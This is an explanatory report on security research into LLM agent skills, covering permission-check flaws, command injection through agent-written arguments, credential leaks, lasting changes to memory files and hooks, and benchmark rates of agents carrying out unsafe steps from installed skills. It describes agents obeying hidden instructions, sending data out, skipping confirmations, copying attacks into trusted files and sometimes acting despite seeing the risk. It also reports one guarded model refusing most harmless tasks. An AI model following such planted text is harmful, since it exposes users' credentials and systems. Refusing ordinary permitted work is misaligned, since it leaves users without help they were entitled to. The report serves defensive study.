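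All 446 flaws had been disclosed and had fixes available. The number partly reflects how closely people had inspected a popular project, and the audit covered no other framework. Still, permission checks in a widely used agent failed in many different ways within a few months, and requiring approval before each action protects users only if the code that enforces it works.

Two general-purpose security scanners, Semgrep and CodeQL, missed most of the flaws when tested on the 217 advisories published from April onward, using rules written from the 229 earlier ones. The table shows the share of later advisories that each scanner detected.

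| Scanner | Standard rules | With the added rules |
|---|---|---|
| Semgrep | 21.7% | 66.8% |
| CodeQL | 13.8% | 75.1% |

The scoring was generous because any warning in a file that the fix had changed counted as a detection, even if the warning was about something else. The added rules also produced many false alarms. On OpenClaw's code as of 5 June 2026, the two scanners gave 3,473 and 3,756 warnings. One reviewer checked 25 from each and judged only 6 of the 50 to be correct. Those six included a sandbox that was off by default and an authorization function that allowed access by default, though a correct warning does not prove that an attacker could exploit the code.

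Some permission flaws are hard to find this way. Even with the added rules, Semgrep detected 37.5% and CodeQL 50% of the 16 advisories about incomplete denylists (lists of what the software should block). A list missing a dangerous entry looks like any other list, so a scanner cannot detect the omission without information about what the developers meant to block.

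## What bundled scripts do to files, credentials and other local resources

Once a command has passed the permission checks, the script it starts can do whatever the user's account and any sandbox allow. The model usually writes that command by filling in the blank in a pattern from SKILL.md, such as `python3 scripts/calc.py eval "<expression>"`. The framework then runs the command and adds whatever the script prints to the context. Microsoft's agent framework instead has a separate tool for running skill scripts, and Cloudflare's runs scripts only if the developer turns the feature on.

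*Carried-Over and Agent-Native Threats in the Supply Chain of LLM Agent Skills* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2026) identifies five weak points that an attacker could exploit even when the skill's author is honest. The attacker controls only outside content that the agent reads, such as an email or a web page, and wants to run code or read credentials on the user's machine.

| Exposure point | When it matters | Origin | Finding |
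|---|---|---|---|
| Install instructions | The model reads SKILL.md | New with agents | About 910 skills contain a risky one |
| The agent's shell | The framework runs the command line | New with agents | Ran the attacker's command for nearly half of 200 flagged skills |
| The skill's own code | The script uses an argument | Inherited from ordinary packages | 315 skills with a confirmed flaw |
| Dependencies | The script calls someone else's library | Inherited from ordinary packages | 1,555 skills with a known flaw, 47 where the agent's input can reach it |
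| Printed credentials | The output returns to the context | New with agents | 22 skills confirmed |

The researchers collected all 48,682 skills on the registry ClawHub in March 2026, of which 44% contained code. Their four main detectors flagged 3,428 suspicious cases. One researcher reviewed all of them, and a second checked samples. The researchers then reproduced 40 cases in a sandbox and ran 200 flagged skills with a live agent. The confirmed counts are lower bounds, partly because the code scanner covered only Python and JavaScript. The verdicts on skill code are the least certain. Two reviewers labelled all of those cases and agreed only moderately, mostly because they differed over whether the agent or the machine's operator sets a given environment variable (a named value that a program receives when it starts).

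### How an argument becomes a command

Suppose a travel skill has the agent copy the destination from an approval email into a booking command. An attacker who can write the email can change the command, as in this simplified example:

```
python3 scripts/book.py --city Lyon
python3 scripts/book.py --city Lyon$(a command of the attacker's choice)
```

The shell, the program that interprets command lines, first runs the text inside `$( )` as a command and replaces that text with the output. The attacker's command therefore finishes before the booking script starts, even if the script has no flaw.

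In ordinary software, a developer writes the call once and can check what goes into it, but an agent writes a new call each time from the user's request, SKILL.md and whatever it has been reading. If an attacker hides a command in the name of the destination city, the agent can copy it into the call while doing what the user wanted, so the attacker doesn't need to give the model a new goal. The text becomes an instruction only when it reaches the shell, which has no information about where it came from. Putting the city in double quotes doesn't help, because the shell still runs commands written inside `$( )`.

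In the live test, the attacker's command ran for 97 of the 200 skills (48.5%). For 95 of those, the agent had put that command unquoted on its own command line. Li, Guo and colleagues then repeated the 97 successful attacks with two different tools. With a shell, 92 worked again, but only 10 did with a tool that passes the program and its arguments to the operating system separately, so that no shell interprets them. Changing one tool in the framework therefore stopped most of the attacks without a change to any skill. In the remaining 10, the skill's own code ran the attacker's text.

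The 48.5% figure is a poor guide to current agents because the test used GPT-4o mini, an old and small model, and sampled only skills that the scanner had flagged. The test also had no user reading permission prompts, where a strange city name might have stood out. In a pilot test, the stronger GPT-4o refused values that were recognisably code. But models tended to tidy up city names while passing web addresses and dates through unchanged, and a sentence in the email asking for an exact copy could override the tidying. Relying on the model to clean its arguments is therefore least effective for values that normally look odd.

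### Flaws in the skill's own code

Text that passes safely through the agent's shell may still be interpreted by a second shell that the script starts. The real travel skill behind the example inserted its arguments into shell commands in nine places, although the commands documented in its SKILL.md don't use that part of the code. A reading skill sent excerpts of an e-book to a language model, asked for a Python function that would find the chapters, and ran whatever came back. If the code failed, the skill sent the error back and tried up to three more times. An attacker could hide an instruction in the book that changes the code the model writes, and the skill would run that code with access to the user's SSH keys (used to log in to other machines).

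The scanner flagged 848 skills for this type of flaw, and the reviewers confirmed 315. A later extension to two more JavaScript file types added 32. When the researchers passed hostile input directly to the scripts, 21 of 22 attacks worked. In the test with a live agent, 70 of the sampled skills had a confirmed flaw, but the agent delivered the attack to that flaw in only 10. In other cases the agent's shell ran the command first, a library was missing, or the input never arrived. The number of flaws therefore overstates how often this agent would trigger them.

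In 81 of the flagged skills, SKILL.md contains instructions for the agent to pass material from the user or from outside sources to the vulnerable script. The format's own guide, Agent Skills' *Using scripts*, recommends rejecting ambiguous input and accepting only fixed sets of values where possible. A fixed set is easy to define for currency codes but harder for web addresses. The guide also prohibits interactive prompts in scripts, because the agent can't answer them and the script would hang. If an action needs human confirmation, the agent or framework therefore has to obtain it.

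### Install instructions and dependencies

Frameworks don't normally run a skill's installer script automatically. Risky commands are more likely to run through SKILL.md, because the model reads that file and can issue any command it finds there. A common example is `curl | bash`, which downloads a program and runs it before anyone can inspect it. Li, Guo and colleagues searched for twelve patterns of this kind and found matches in the SKILL.md files of 3,440 skills. Most matches were security warnings or placeholders. After checking samples, they estimate that about 910 skills have a real risky instruction in SKILL.md, compared with about 40 that have one in an installer. They did not measure how often agents follow these instructions.

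Many scripts also need libraries written by other people. The threat taxonomy by Li, Wu and colleagues describes how an attacker can exploit this. A script names a library without fixing its version, and a reviewer finds nothing wrong. The attacker later publishes a malicious release, and the next run installs it without notifying the user. AI-written skills also sometimes name packages that don't exist, and an attacker can register those names.

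Agent Skills therefore recommends pinning, which means fixing the version of each library. But a pinned version also keeps its flaws. Of the 3,128 ClawHub skills whose library versions the scanner could determine, 1,555 (49.6%) used a version with a known security flaw. In 78.3% of these, at least one flaw was public when the author published the skill; the figure is 57.1% when counting only pinned versions. The flaws had typically been public for almost two years. Most of the exact Python pins with flaws came from five authors, who had included complete lists of the software on a machine.

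Six months later, 88.7% of the flaws remained, and developers had removed the vulnerable library in only 1.7% of cases. Developers had released new versions of over half of the skills in that time, which means many were still maintaining their skills but not addressing the vulnerable libraries.

The danger is smaller than these numbers suggest, because the agent's input could reach the vulnerable function in only 47 of the 1,555 skills (3.0%). Many skills list libraries that their scripts never load, or load them without calling the vulnerable function. All 14 dependency attacks that the researchers tried in the sandbox failed. Their recommendation to fix flaws in the skill's own scripts first makes sense. But the 3% figure doesn't apply to a deliberately malicious library, which can do harm as soon as the script loads it.

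A skill may also use other skills, each with its own libraries. In *Skills Are Not Islands*, Jia, Zhao and colleagues (2026) traced these chains of dependencies through 1.43 million skills listed on the registry SkillsMP. Their software searched headers, instructions and code for evidence of them, and did well when checked against 500 skills that two researchers had labelled by hand.

| Direct dependency | Share of skills |
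|---|---|
| Outside services, such as a web interface | 22.3% |
| Software packages | 15.5% |
| Other skills | 8.9% |
| At least one of these | 36.6% |

Only 1.4% of skills had a header field that could declare a dependency, so a person who reads one SKILL.md can miss most of what comes with it. One skill for designing Windows 95-style web pages lists three other skills and no packages, but its full chain includes 1,754 packages. In the two main package registries, for JavaScript and Python, over 70% of the traced package dependencies came through other skills.

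Security warning signs also appear along these dependency chains. Jia and colleagues found 3,413 skills that lead to axios, a JavaScript library that attackers had compromised, and 3,345 of them reach it only through a dependency. In the cases they inspected, the problem was install instructions that didn't pin a version, so the user gets whichever version is available that day. They present these findings as signals for an audit, not confirmed vulnerabilities. Their counts include optional dependencies, and most packages in a long chain may never run.

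### Credentials in files and in printed output

A script on a developer's computer can often read SSH keys and cloud credentials, and environment variables may hold passwords. Li, Wu and colleagues note that a script reading environment variables leaves no trace in file-access records. They also describe a demonstration by the security company Mitiga in which a skill sent out an entire codebase over four user interactions and left the audit log empty.

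Credential-theft campaigns use this access deliberately, but honest developers' skills leak secrets too. In *How Your Credentials Are Leaked by LLM Agent Skills*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) randomly sampled 17,022 of the 170,226 skills on SkillsMP in February 2026, then used text searches and code analysis to narrow the sample to 3,156 candidates. They ran each candidate with Claude Code in a container stocked with fake credentials, three times on a normal task and three times with a hostile instruction in the material the skill was processing. They monitored network traffic, file writes and printed output, then reviewed the suspicious cases by hand.

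They found 520 skills (3.1%) that leaked credentials, and judged 83 of them malicious and 437 merely vulnerable. The vulnerable skills leaked credentials in four ways, some in more than one.

| How the credential leaks | Issues | Skills |
|---|---|---|
| The script prints it, or a service returns it in a response | 1,007 | 352 |
| The author wrote it into the skill's files | 249 | 107 |
| The skill passes it in a command-line argument or web address | 110 | 77 |
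| It remains in temporary files, caches or command history | 5 | 5 |

Programmers often print a login token to check that signing in works, and normally only they see it. When a skill's script does this, the agent framework puts the printed token into the model's context. One skill for Google Workspace printed both its access token and the refresh token used to obtain new ones. Once a token is in the context, an attacker can request it through a hidden instruction on a web page the agent later reads, without any access to the user's files.

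Scripts can also expose passwords through command-line arguments. They can't prompt for a password, so under the format's guide they take input through flags, environment variables or standard input. If an author uses a flag for a password, other programs on the machine can read it, and it may also appear in the framework's logs.

In three quarters of the affected skills, the leak was apparent only from reading the instructions and the code together. SKILL.md might tell the agent to collect a key, while the script sends it to an address that SKILL.md never mentions.

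Credentials written into the skill's files expose the author more than the user, since anyone who downloads the skill can use them. The author has to revoke these credentials, because deleting them from the original repository doesn't remove them from existing copies. Chen and colleagues found such secrets in more than 50 independent copies after developers had removed them from the original repositories.

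How skills leak secrets by printing them is well established, but the two large studies' estimates of how many skills do so differ about sevenfold. Chen and colleagues found the problem in 352 of 17,022 skills, about 2%. Li, Guo and colleagues confirmed only 22 cases among 48,682 skills on ClawHub, and a sample of the cases they had not fully reviewed suggests about 125 more, which would bring the total to 0.3%. The studies used different registries, and running a skill reveals secrets that don't appear in its code. Definitions probably matter too, since the ClawHub reviewers counted only genuine secret values, while Chen and colleagues' examples of sensitive output include user IDs.

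### Changes that outlast the task

Some of the changes a script makes stay on the machine after it exits and take effect later, even if the user has deleted the skill.

| What the script changes | What happens later |
|---|---|
| Memory notes or instruction files such as CLAUDE.md | The agent reads them in a new session and may follow them |
| Hooks in the agent's settings | The framework runs a command at a fixed moment, such as before every tool call |
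| Service addresses in the settings | The agent sends its requests to a different server |
| Hooks in the version-control program Git | Git runs a command at every commit, with or without an agent |
| Scheduled jobs | The operating system starts a program at set times |

Hooks written into Claude Code's settings file outlast the session, unlike those in a skill's header. *Authoring Agent Skills* (2026), a guide to writing skills, recommends them for steps that must happen every time. A user's request can also call for a lasting change. In one test scenario in *Runaway Reaction* (2026), a study of harmless skills that combine into harmful behaviour, the user asks the agent to tidy a shell script and register it with an installed Git-hook skill. The script then runs before every commit, which is useful or dangerous depending on what it contains.

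OpenClaw and similar agents keep their identity and memory in Markdown files, according to *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026), so editing text files is enough to change them. In *Bad Memory* (2026), Gadgil, Alexander and colleagues tested how much harm such files can do once an attacker has altered them. They built a workspace for a fictional software engineer, planted one hostile instruction at a time and gave Claude Code or Codex an ordinary task. They ran each test ten times and recorded the share of trials in which the agent followed the instruction.

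| Model | Add code that prints the user's private SSH key | Install an outdated, vulnerable package | Recommend a particular credit card |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku 4.5 | 80% | 100% | 10% |
| Opus 4.7 | 0% | 90% | 0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 30% | 0% | 40% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | 80% | 100% |

The columns aren't comparable because each instruction was in a different file, and ten trials is a small sample. Still, the stronger models refused the blatant theft and mostly accepted the bad package, whose installation looks like routine project setup. GPT-5.2 scored zero for the package because it never ran the installation, but that doesn't show caution, since in one case it copied the instruction into AGENTS.md, a more trusted file that Codex loads automatically.

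Refusing an instruction also doesn't remove it. In a series of test sessions with the same attack, Opus 4.7 never added the key-printing code but left the instruction in place every time, so a weaker model could follow it later. Haiku 4.5's rate of adding the code rose from 60% in the first task to 100% in the second, apparently because the project now contained a file with the same code.

In early trials, Gadgil and colleagues had little success getting agents to alter these files through hostile outside content. A script can instead write to the files directly if the operating system permits it. The researchers cite a demonstration by Cisco in which a malicious JavaScript package changed Claude Code's global memory files and a hook, and so remained active across projects and restarts. Anthropic has since fixed that vulnerability.

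Deliberate persistence seems rare in the skills that researchers have examined. Chen and colleagues recorded 337 issues in malicious skills and classed only one as persistence, a category that includes planted login keys and regular contact with an attacker's server. A single successful change can still last a long time, so a user who removes a suspect skill should also check memory files, settings, hooks and scheduled jobs.

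Deleting a skill can also leave enough material to recreate it. In *OBLIVION*, Shan, Qian and colleagues (2026) built 88 test cases in which old transcripts, archives, memory entries or tool descriptions still held parts of a removed skill. Without a defence, rebuilding the skill succeeded in all 88 cases. Cleaning up the leftovers and blocking attempts to save or run the rebuilt skill reduced this to 10. The effects were simulated in a benchmark designed for this attack, so the results show that leftovers can be enough to rebuild a skill but don't measure how often agents would use them.

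Self-evolving agents, which write new skills from records of their own past work, face a related risk. In *SkillJack* (Ying, Wu and colleagues, 2026), the attacker plants a poisoned record in the agent's history without touching the skill library, and the agent then turns that record into a skill. Across 25 matched tasks, such skills triggered the harmful behaviour in 40% of cases. The skills remained after the researchers deleted the poisoned records, and the rate was still 32%.

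The SkillJack figures come from one model, DeepSeek-v4-flash. The researchers scored the skills that the agent selected but did not carry out the harmful actions on live services. They tested two research systems, not agents that load skills from a registry. But mainstream products are also starting to save experience as skills. Anthropic's Claude Code can record the install commands, environment variables and launch script that got a project running, and save them as a project skill for later runs and other agents to follow.

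## How often agents carry out unsafe steps from installed skills

Several benchmarks from 2026 install an unsafe skill, give the agent an ordinary request and record whether the agent carries out the harmful step. The main ones are *AgentTrap* (Zhuang, Xing and colleagues, 2026), *OpenSkillRisk* and *SkillSafetyBench* (Jin, Zeng and colleagues, 2026). The harmful step occurred in from about 16% to 82% of cases, depending on the agent and the test.

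These rates apply when a user has already installed an unsafe skill and asks for something it covers. They don't measure how likely a user is to come across such a skill, and none of the three collections resembles what a user would find by browsing a registry. Zhuang and colleagues spread their malicious tasks across 16 kinds of harm, although a few kinds dominate among suspicious skills on ClawHub. OpenSkillRisk's researchers searched 175,891 skills for dangerous ones and kept 263.

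### How the tests work

In one AgentTrap task, the user asks for a status email to a single address, but the skill's delivery template adds a hidden second recipient. An agent that follows the template sends the email to both addresses, and the user sees that the job is done without noticing the leak. Ten of the malicious tasks use unsafe skills that were widely downloaded on ClawHub. For the other 81, the researchers added attacks to popular harmless skills. Another 50 tasks contain no attack and test whether the agent refuses legitimate work.

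OpenSkillRisk classifies 139 of its skills as obviously malicious, such as a monitoring skill that has the agent collect SSH keys and cloud credentials. The other 124 are contextually risky, much like Skill-Inject's contextual injections. One such skill helps write a guide from internal documents but also sends the text to an outside service, so the agent should ask first.

In SkillSafetyBench, Jin and colleagues altered container settings, memory files, software libraries, and document collections that the agent searches, in addition to the skill's text and scripts. Some of these additional changes could arrive with a skill, but an attacker might have to make others separately.

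| | AgentTrap | OpenSkillRisk | SkillSafetyBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published | May 2026 | July 2026 | May 2026 |
| Unsafe cases | 91 | 263 | 155, built on 47 tasks |
| Grouping | 16 kinds of impact | 7 categories | 6 risk domains |
| Agents tested | 8 models alone, 6 of them also in a framework | 15 pairings of 13 models and 3 frameworks | 9 pairings of 7 models and 4 frameworks |
| Who or what judges a run | Recorded evidence where it is clear, otherwise a model | A model | A program written for each case |

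OpenSkillRisk counts an attempted harmful action even if the sandbox blocks its effect. Its figures also depend on which model judges the runs. Two other models judged a subset of the runs and agreed with the main judge on whether the agent had acted dangerously in 89% and 79% of cases, so a difference of a few points between agents is weak evidence that one is safer than the other.

### The rates, and how far they depend on the test

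In OpenSkillRisk, the attack success rate ranged from 17.1% for Opus 4.6 in Claude Code to 52.9% for Gemini 2.5 Pro in Gemini CLI. Jin and colleagues found a similar range, from 15.5% for the same Opus pairing to 50.3% for GLM-5.1 in Codex. But the similar ranges hide large differences for individual agents. Five pairings appear in both studies:

| Framework and model | OpenSkillRisk (%) | SkillSafetyBench (%) |
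|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Opus 4.6 | 17.1 | 15.5 |
| Claude Code, GLM-5.1 | 20.9 | 33.5 |
| Codex, GPT-5.4 | 19.4 | 44.5 |
| Codex, GLM-5.1 | 18.6 | 50.3 |
| Gemini CLI, Gemini 3 Flash | 43.7 | 48.4 |

Both Codex rates are more than twice as high in SkillSafetyBench as in OpenSkillRisk. This is likely in part because OpenSkillRisk gives every agent a standing instruction to put the user's goal ahead of the skill's instructions and to consider that the user may not know about hidden risks. Most users don't write such an instruction, so OpenSkillRisk's rates may be too low for ordinary use. SkillSafetyBench also tests attacks through more kinds of files.

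Some of the unsafe actions would have happened without the skill. The OpenSkillRisk researchers repeated the tasks with no skill installed, using three models.

| Model | Obviously malicious: without skill → with skill (%) | Contextually risky: without skill → with skill (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini | 2.2 → 29.5 | 16.1 → 50.0 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 5.8 → 40.3 | 25.0 → 47.6 |
| Haiku 4.5 | 5.8 → 15.8 | 5.6 → 25.8 |

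The skills clearly made all three models less safe. But Gemini 3 Flash already acted unsafely in a quarter of the contextual tasks, for example by reading sensitive files it didn't need, so the skills account for only part of the 47.6%.

An attack can also interfere with the user's work. On 60 SkillSafetyBench cases, GPT-5.4 in Codex completed 50.0% of the tasks without tampering and 31.7% under attack. But some attacks succeeded in runs that completed the whole task, so completing the task does not show that the run was safe.

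### Which harms get through, and why

OpenSkillRisk sorts its skills by their main harmful effect. The table gives the average attack success rate for each category and how often agents recognised the risk and told the user.

| Category | What the skill does | Attack success (%) | Risk reported (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authority expansion | Obtains new credentials, logins or privileges | 50.0 | 31.6 |
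| Control-plane hijacking | Changes how the agent makes decisions, for instance by having it skip confirmations | 49.7 | 19.0 |
| Data harvesting | Collects sensitive data without sending it anywhere | 34.6 | 57.0 |
| External state manipulation | Changes remote systems or accounts | 32.8 | 54.5 |
| Persistence implantation | Leaves something behind that affects later sessions | 25.0 | 62.8 |
| Outbound exfiltration | Sends local information to an outside destination | 18.5 | 70.1 |
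| Execution bootstrapping | Downloads or runs additional code | 15.8 | 66.2 |

Agents were fairly good at noticing strange downloads and data leaving the machine, but much worse at noticing changes to their own authority or rules. The pattern was similar in SkillSafetyBench, where attacks that misled the agent through examples, summaries or reference material succeeded in 58.7% of cases on average, and those that led it to exceed its authority in 49.3%. Attacks through tampered programs and runtime tools succeeded in 19.2%. In AgentTrap, attacks on system settings, agent configuration and MCP connections were among the most successful, and Zhuang and colleagues suggest this is because these attacks look like normal setup work.

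The benchmarks' results differ more for lasting changes. In SkillSafetyBench, attacks meant to leave something behind, evade auditing or corrupt memory succeeded 46.6% of the time, almost twice the persistence rate in OpenSkillRisk. The categories don't match exactly, and OpenSkillRisk's persistence skills may be cruder.

OpenSkillRisk identifies three ways agents fail. In the most common, the agent carries out the harmful step with no sign of recognising the risk. This happened in about 24% of cases, averaged over the 15 pairings.

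Less often, the agent sees the risk and acts anyway. This happened in about 4% of cases, including those where the agent warned the user only after the damage. Gemini 3.1 Pro did it most, in 8.0% of cases, even though it was among the better models at reporting risks. A late warning can still help the user revoke a leaked key.

Agents also exceed the user's request by treating a skill's procedure as permission. This overlaps with the other two failures, and the researchers don't count it separately. Its effect is clearest with contextually risky skills. Agents collected data in 12.8% of cases when a skill obviously existed to steal it, but in 54.8% when the collection looked like part of the task. Across all categories, the average rate rose from 22.0% for obviously malicious skills to 35.6% for contextually risky ones.

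Some agents that avoided the harmful step were much more useful than others. GPT-5.4 in Codex warned the user and finished the task safely in 73.8% of cases. Sonnet 4.6 in Claude Code had a slightly lower attack success rate, but it warned the user and abandoned the task in 38.4% of cases.

Agents can become more alert if they read a warning before a task. The researchers wrote a guard skill that describes the seven categories. Installing it reduced attack success by only 1 to 4 percentage points, because agents opened the guard only if they already suspected something. When the researchers loaded it before every task, attack success fell from 20.5% to 7.2% for Haiku 4.5, but the model also refused 60% of 40 harmless tasks. For Gemini 3 Flash, attack success fell from 43.7% to 22.4%, and the model refused only 5% of the harmless tasks. The guard covers the same categories as the test, so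 it would probably work less well against unfamiliar attacks.

Jin and colleagues found a similar trade-off in Codex, where written safety policies reduced both attack success and task completion. In Claude Code, they tested guardrails that blocked several risky tool calls but did not lower the overall attack success rate.

### What the framework changes

Zhuang and colleagues tested six models twice, once with only a minimal set of tools and once inside an agent framework. In both settings, the benchmark's own software carried out the actions, so the comparison mainly reflects how a framework loads skills and steers the model, not how well its sandbox works.

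A run counts as blocked only if the agent reached the attack and explicitly refused it, warned about it or made it harmless. The "neither" column combines runs that never reached the attack with runs that reached the relevant steps but showed neither harm nor an explicit block. A run is inconclusive if there is too little evidence to judge it, for instance because the test software failed. Each row covers the 91 malicious tasks.

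| Model | Setting | Attack succeeded | Blocked | Neither | Inconclusive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6 | Alone | 17 | 30 | 42 | 2 |
| Sonnet 4.6 | Claude Code | 33 | 56 | 0 | 2 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | Alone | 43 | 0 | 48 | 0 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | Codex CLI | 64 | 2 | 25 | 0 |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | Alone | 55 | 0 | 36 | 0 |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | Codex CLI | 54 | 2 | 31 | 4 |
| Claude Haiku | Alone | 27 | 1 | 7 | 56 |
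| Claude Haiku | Claude Code | 72 | 3 | 15 | 1 |
| Kimi K2.6 | Alone | 75 | 5 | 10 | 1 |

Running Sonnet 4.6 in Claude Code instead of alone nearly doubled both the successful attacks and the blocked ones. Sonnet alone had 42 runs with neither outcome, but in Claude Code it had none, because the agent followed the skills further and met more attacks. Among the runs where an attack either succeeded or was blocked, it succeeded in 17 of 47 (36%) when Sonnet worked alone and 33 of 89 (37%) in Claude Code. The framework seems to have changed how often Sonnet faced an attack more than how it responded, although the extra attacks may have been easier or harder to spot.

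GPT-5.4-mini also encountered more attacks in its framework but blocked only two of them, so nearly all the additional attacks succeeded. Codex CLI barely changed the number of successful attacks on GPT-5.3 Codex.

The Haiku rows can't be used to tell whether Claude Code makes the model less safe, because 56 of the runs with Haiku alone were inconclusive. Zhuang and colleagues interpret the higher number of successes in Claude Code as the framework reaching more malicious workflows. But depending on how the inconclusive runs would have ended, Haiku alone could have had anywhere from 27 to 83 successes, and 83 is more than it had in Claude Code. Among the conclusive runs, the success rates are almost equal, at 77% alone and 80% in Claude Code.

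Results for two models in OpenClaw are also unreliable. The researchers warn that the combination of these models with OpenClaw was unstable, and the published counts for each model add up to 100, although there were only 91 tasks.

A tendency to avoid refusing legitimate work doesn't seem to explain why agents carried out the unsafe steps. Sonnet refused 5 of the 50 harmless tasks outside Claude Code and none within it, and no other agent refused any.

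A user's standing instructions could also affect the outcome. Zhuang and colleagues gave Sonnet in Claude Code the instruction and memory files of an imaginary solo developer who has approved all destructive commands in advance, wants no confirmation questions and keeps passwords in plain text. Across 91 tasks, blocks fell from 56 to 52 and successes from 33 to 31. The drop of four blocks is small and could be chance, though the researchers describe the change as material. The more striking result is how little effect such reckless instructions had. The researchers tested only one model and one profile, so this may not hold for others.

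Other studies also find that the framework matters, but their results differ on which is safer. In SkillSafetyBench, GLM-5.1 did much worse in Codex than in Claude Code, while MiniMax-M2.7 had nearly the same rate in both (33.5% and 34.2%). In OpenSkillRisk, the rates for GLM-5.1 and DeepSeek V3.2 each differed by less than four points between the two frameworks, in opposite directions. *V3AST-Bench* (2026), which tested 51 combinations of 11 models and 5 frameworks on coding tasks in general, also found that a framework's effect varied with the model and the risk.

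The way a framework presents a skill may explain part of the effect. In *Can Agents Trust Their Skills?*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) examined 11 open-source agents and confirmed 104 flaws that let text in a skill control a sensitive operation, such as a shell command or a network request. When they gave the agents the same text as a direct prompt, only 33 still worked. OpenClaw, for example, lists installed skills in a section marked as mandatory and has the model follow the matching SKILL.md, so the model is told to trust the text before reading it.

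Wang and colleagues also ran 633 real skills, and about a quarter of the 2,963 tests reached the vulnerable code. That alone causes no harm, but it means ordinary use of skills can reach the same vulnerabilities.

### Models released later in 2026

Later benchmarks include newer models and different kinds of attack. *MMSkillRisk* (September 2026) hides the harmful instruction in a picture that the skill uses for teaching, for instance as a note on a screenshot. SKILL.md only directs the agent to the picture. For comparison, the researchers wrote the same instruction openly in SKILL.md and left the pictures clean. They ran 108 cases with each of nine pairings.

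| Framework and model | Attack success, text (%) | Attack success, picture (%) | Picture attack and user's task both succeeded (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex, GPT-5.6-Sol | 59.3 | 81.5 | 72.2 |
| Codex, Kimi-K2.6 | 32.4 | 65.7 | 49.1 |
| Codex, Kimi-K3 | 14.8 | 38.0 | 37.0 |
| Codex, Qwen3.8-Flash-Next | 13.0 | 32.4 | 32.4 |
| Claude Code, Kimi-K2.6 | 36.1 | 50.9 | 35.2 |
| Claude Code, Kimi-K3 | 13.0 | 17.6 | 17.6 |
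| Claude Code, Qwen3.8-Flash-Next | 21.3 | 27.8 | 27.8 |
| Claude Code, Opus 4.6 | 8.3 | 12.0 | 8.3 |
| DeepSeek's framework, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 42.6 | 62.0 | 49.1 |
| All | 26.7 | 43.1 | 36.5 |

For every pairing of model and framework, the attack succeeded more often when the instruction was in a picture than when it was in plain text. All three models tested in both frameworks were more vulnerable in Codex when the instruction was in a picture, but two of them were more vulnerable in Claude Code when it was in plain text. Which framework is safer therefore depends on the form of the attack, even within one benchmark.

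The run records also show whether an agent resisted an instruction or missed it. In Claude Code, Kimi-K3 noticed the hidden instruction in 99.1% of cases and tried to carry it out in 17.6%. Kimi-K2.6 noticed it in only 53.7% but acted on it almost every time it did. Much of Kimi-K2.6's apparent safety therefore came from not reading the image closely, and a version that reads images better could be less safe.

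When an unsafe instruction is in a picture, the skill's text still affects whether the agent follows it. The rate at which Kimi-K3 in Codex carried out the unsafe step fell from 38.0% to 7.4% when the original SKILL.md was restored and the altered pictures were left in place. The model mostly treated the instruction as background unless SKILL.md presented the picture as part of the procedure.

*SkillLifeBench* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studies skills that change after the user has started relying on them. In one case, the user has updated a skill to fix a flaw, but a saved reference still runs the old version, which adds private project data to a published file. The agent can inspect version and approval records, choose another version or do the job without the skill. Each of 14 models attempted 60 tasks of this kind, with and without an attack.

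Agents completed the user's task in 77.5% of the 840 runs with an attack, but in 103 of those completed runs they also achieved the attacker's goal. The table shows four of the models.

| Model | Tasks completed without an attack | Tasks completed under attack | Of these, attacker's goal also achieved |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 60 | 60 | 2 |
| Sonnet 5 | 53 | 55 | 2 |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 53 | 51 | 17 |
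| GPT-6-Luna | 20 | 19 | 0 |

Sonnet 5 did far better than Sonnet 4.6 at avoiding unsafe steps, which suggests that newer models can improve. GPT-6-Luna's zero is less impressive because the model completed only a third of the tasks even without an attack. The last column also leaves out runs in which the attack succeeded but the user's task failed.

Attackers can also adapt to the model. *Chaining Skills to Hijack LLM Agents* (2026) tested an attack that was spread over several skills and refined using feedback from test runs. The attack produced the intended harmful action in 512 of 690 attempts across six models.

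A single rate is weak evidence of how safely a model handles skills. GPT-5.6-Sol had one of the best results in SkillLifeBench but the worst in MMSkillRisk, whether the harmful instruction was in text or in pictures. The two benchmarks used different frameworks and required the agent to notice different things. In SkillLifeBench, the agent could compare a skill with version and approval records, whereas in MMSkillRisk the harmful step looked like an ordinary part of the procedure and the agent had no record to check it against.

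## What scans and incidents show about public skill registries

Published estimates of the share of unsafe skills in public registries run from 0.16% to more than half, mostly because researchers counted different things. Many skills have some risky feature, but those that researchers have confirmed as deliberately harmful make up well under 1% of the large collections. A single malicious campaign can push that share above 10% on one registry for a time.

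### Skills with risky features

For *Agent Skills in the Wild* (2026), Liu, Wang and colleagues collected 42,447 skills from two registries, skills.rest and SkillsMP, in December 2025. They kept 31,132 after removing duplicates, non-English skills, skills with fewer than ten lines of instructions, and 7,353 skills whose source repositories no longer existed.

Two automatic tools screened these skills. One searched the instructions and scripts for 14 kinds of risky pattern, and the other looked for problems such as invisible text, secrets and attempts to manipulate a model. Together they flagged 12,847 skills, which a language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then reviewed in full. It classified 8,126 skills, 26.1% of those analysed, as having at least one of the patterns. The researchers also tested the method on 200 skills that two people had labelled. It found 52 of the 63 skills with a problem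 and wrongly flagged 8 others.

The paper calls all of these patterns vulnerabilities, whether the code is malicious, careless or otherwise potentially dangerous. Just under half of the flagged skills (3,985) had only low-severity problems, such as a library without a fixed version. Another 2,522 had medium-severity ones, such as sending data to an outside address, which could be an attack or a mistake. The remaining 1,619, or 5.2% of all the skills, had high-severity patterns that the researchers consider strong signs of malicious intent.

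The 5.2% is too high as an estimate of malicious skills. When Liu, Wang and colleagues reviewed the 87 highest-risk skills by hand, they found clear signs of malicious intent in only 23. The high-severity patterns include reading credentials and fetching a script from the web, and legitimate skills also do both. False positives are a particular problem with security tools. In a smaller sample, the software flagged 60 of 89 security-testing skills, but about two thirds of those were doing what such tools are meant to do.

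*Semia* (Wen, Li and colleagues, 2026) examines 13,728 skills, mostly from the OpenClaw ecosystem, for a different weakness, which is whether text from an outsider could lead the agent to take a high-impact action without an approval step. The main example is a skill with a cryptocurrency wallet. Its SKILL.md requires the operator's approval for transfers to outside wallets but lets transfers between agents go through immediately. An attacker could message the agent asking for $500 for "my agent account", and the agent might pay because the skill's rules allow it.

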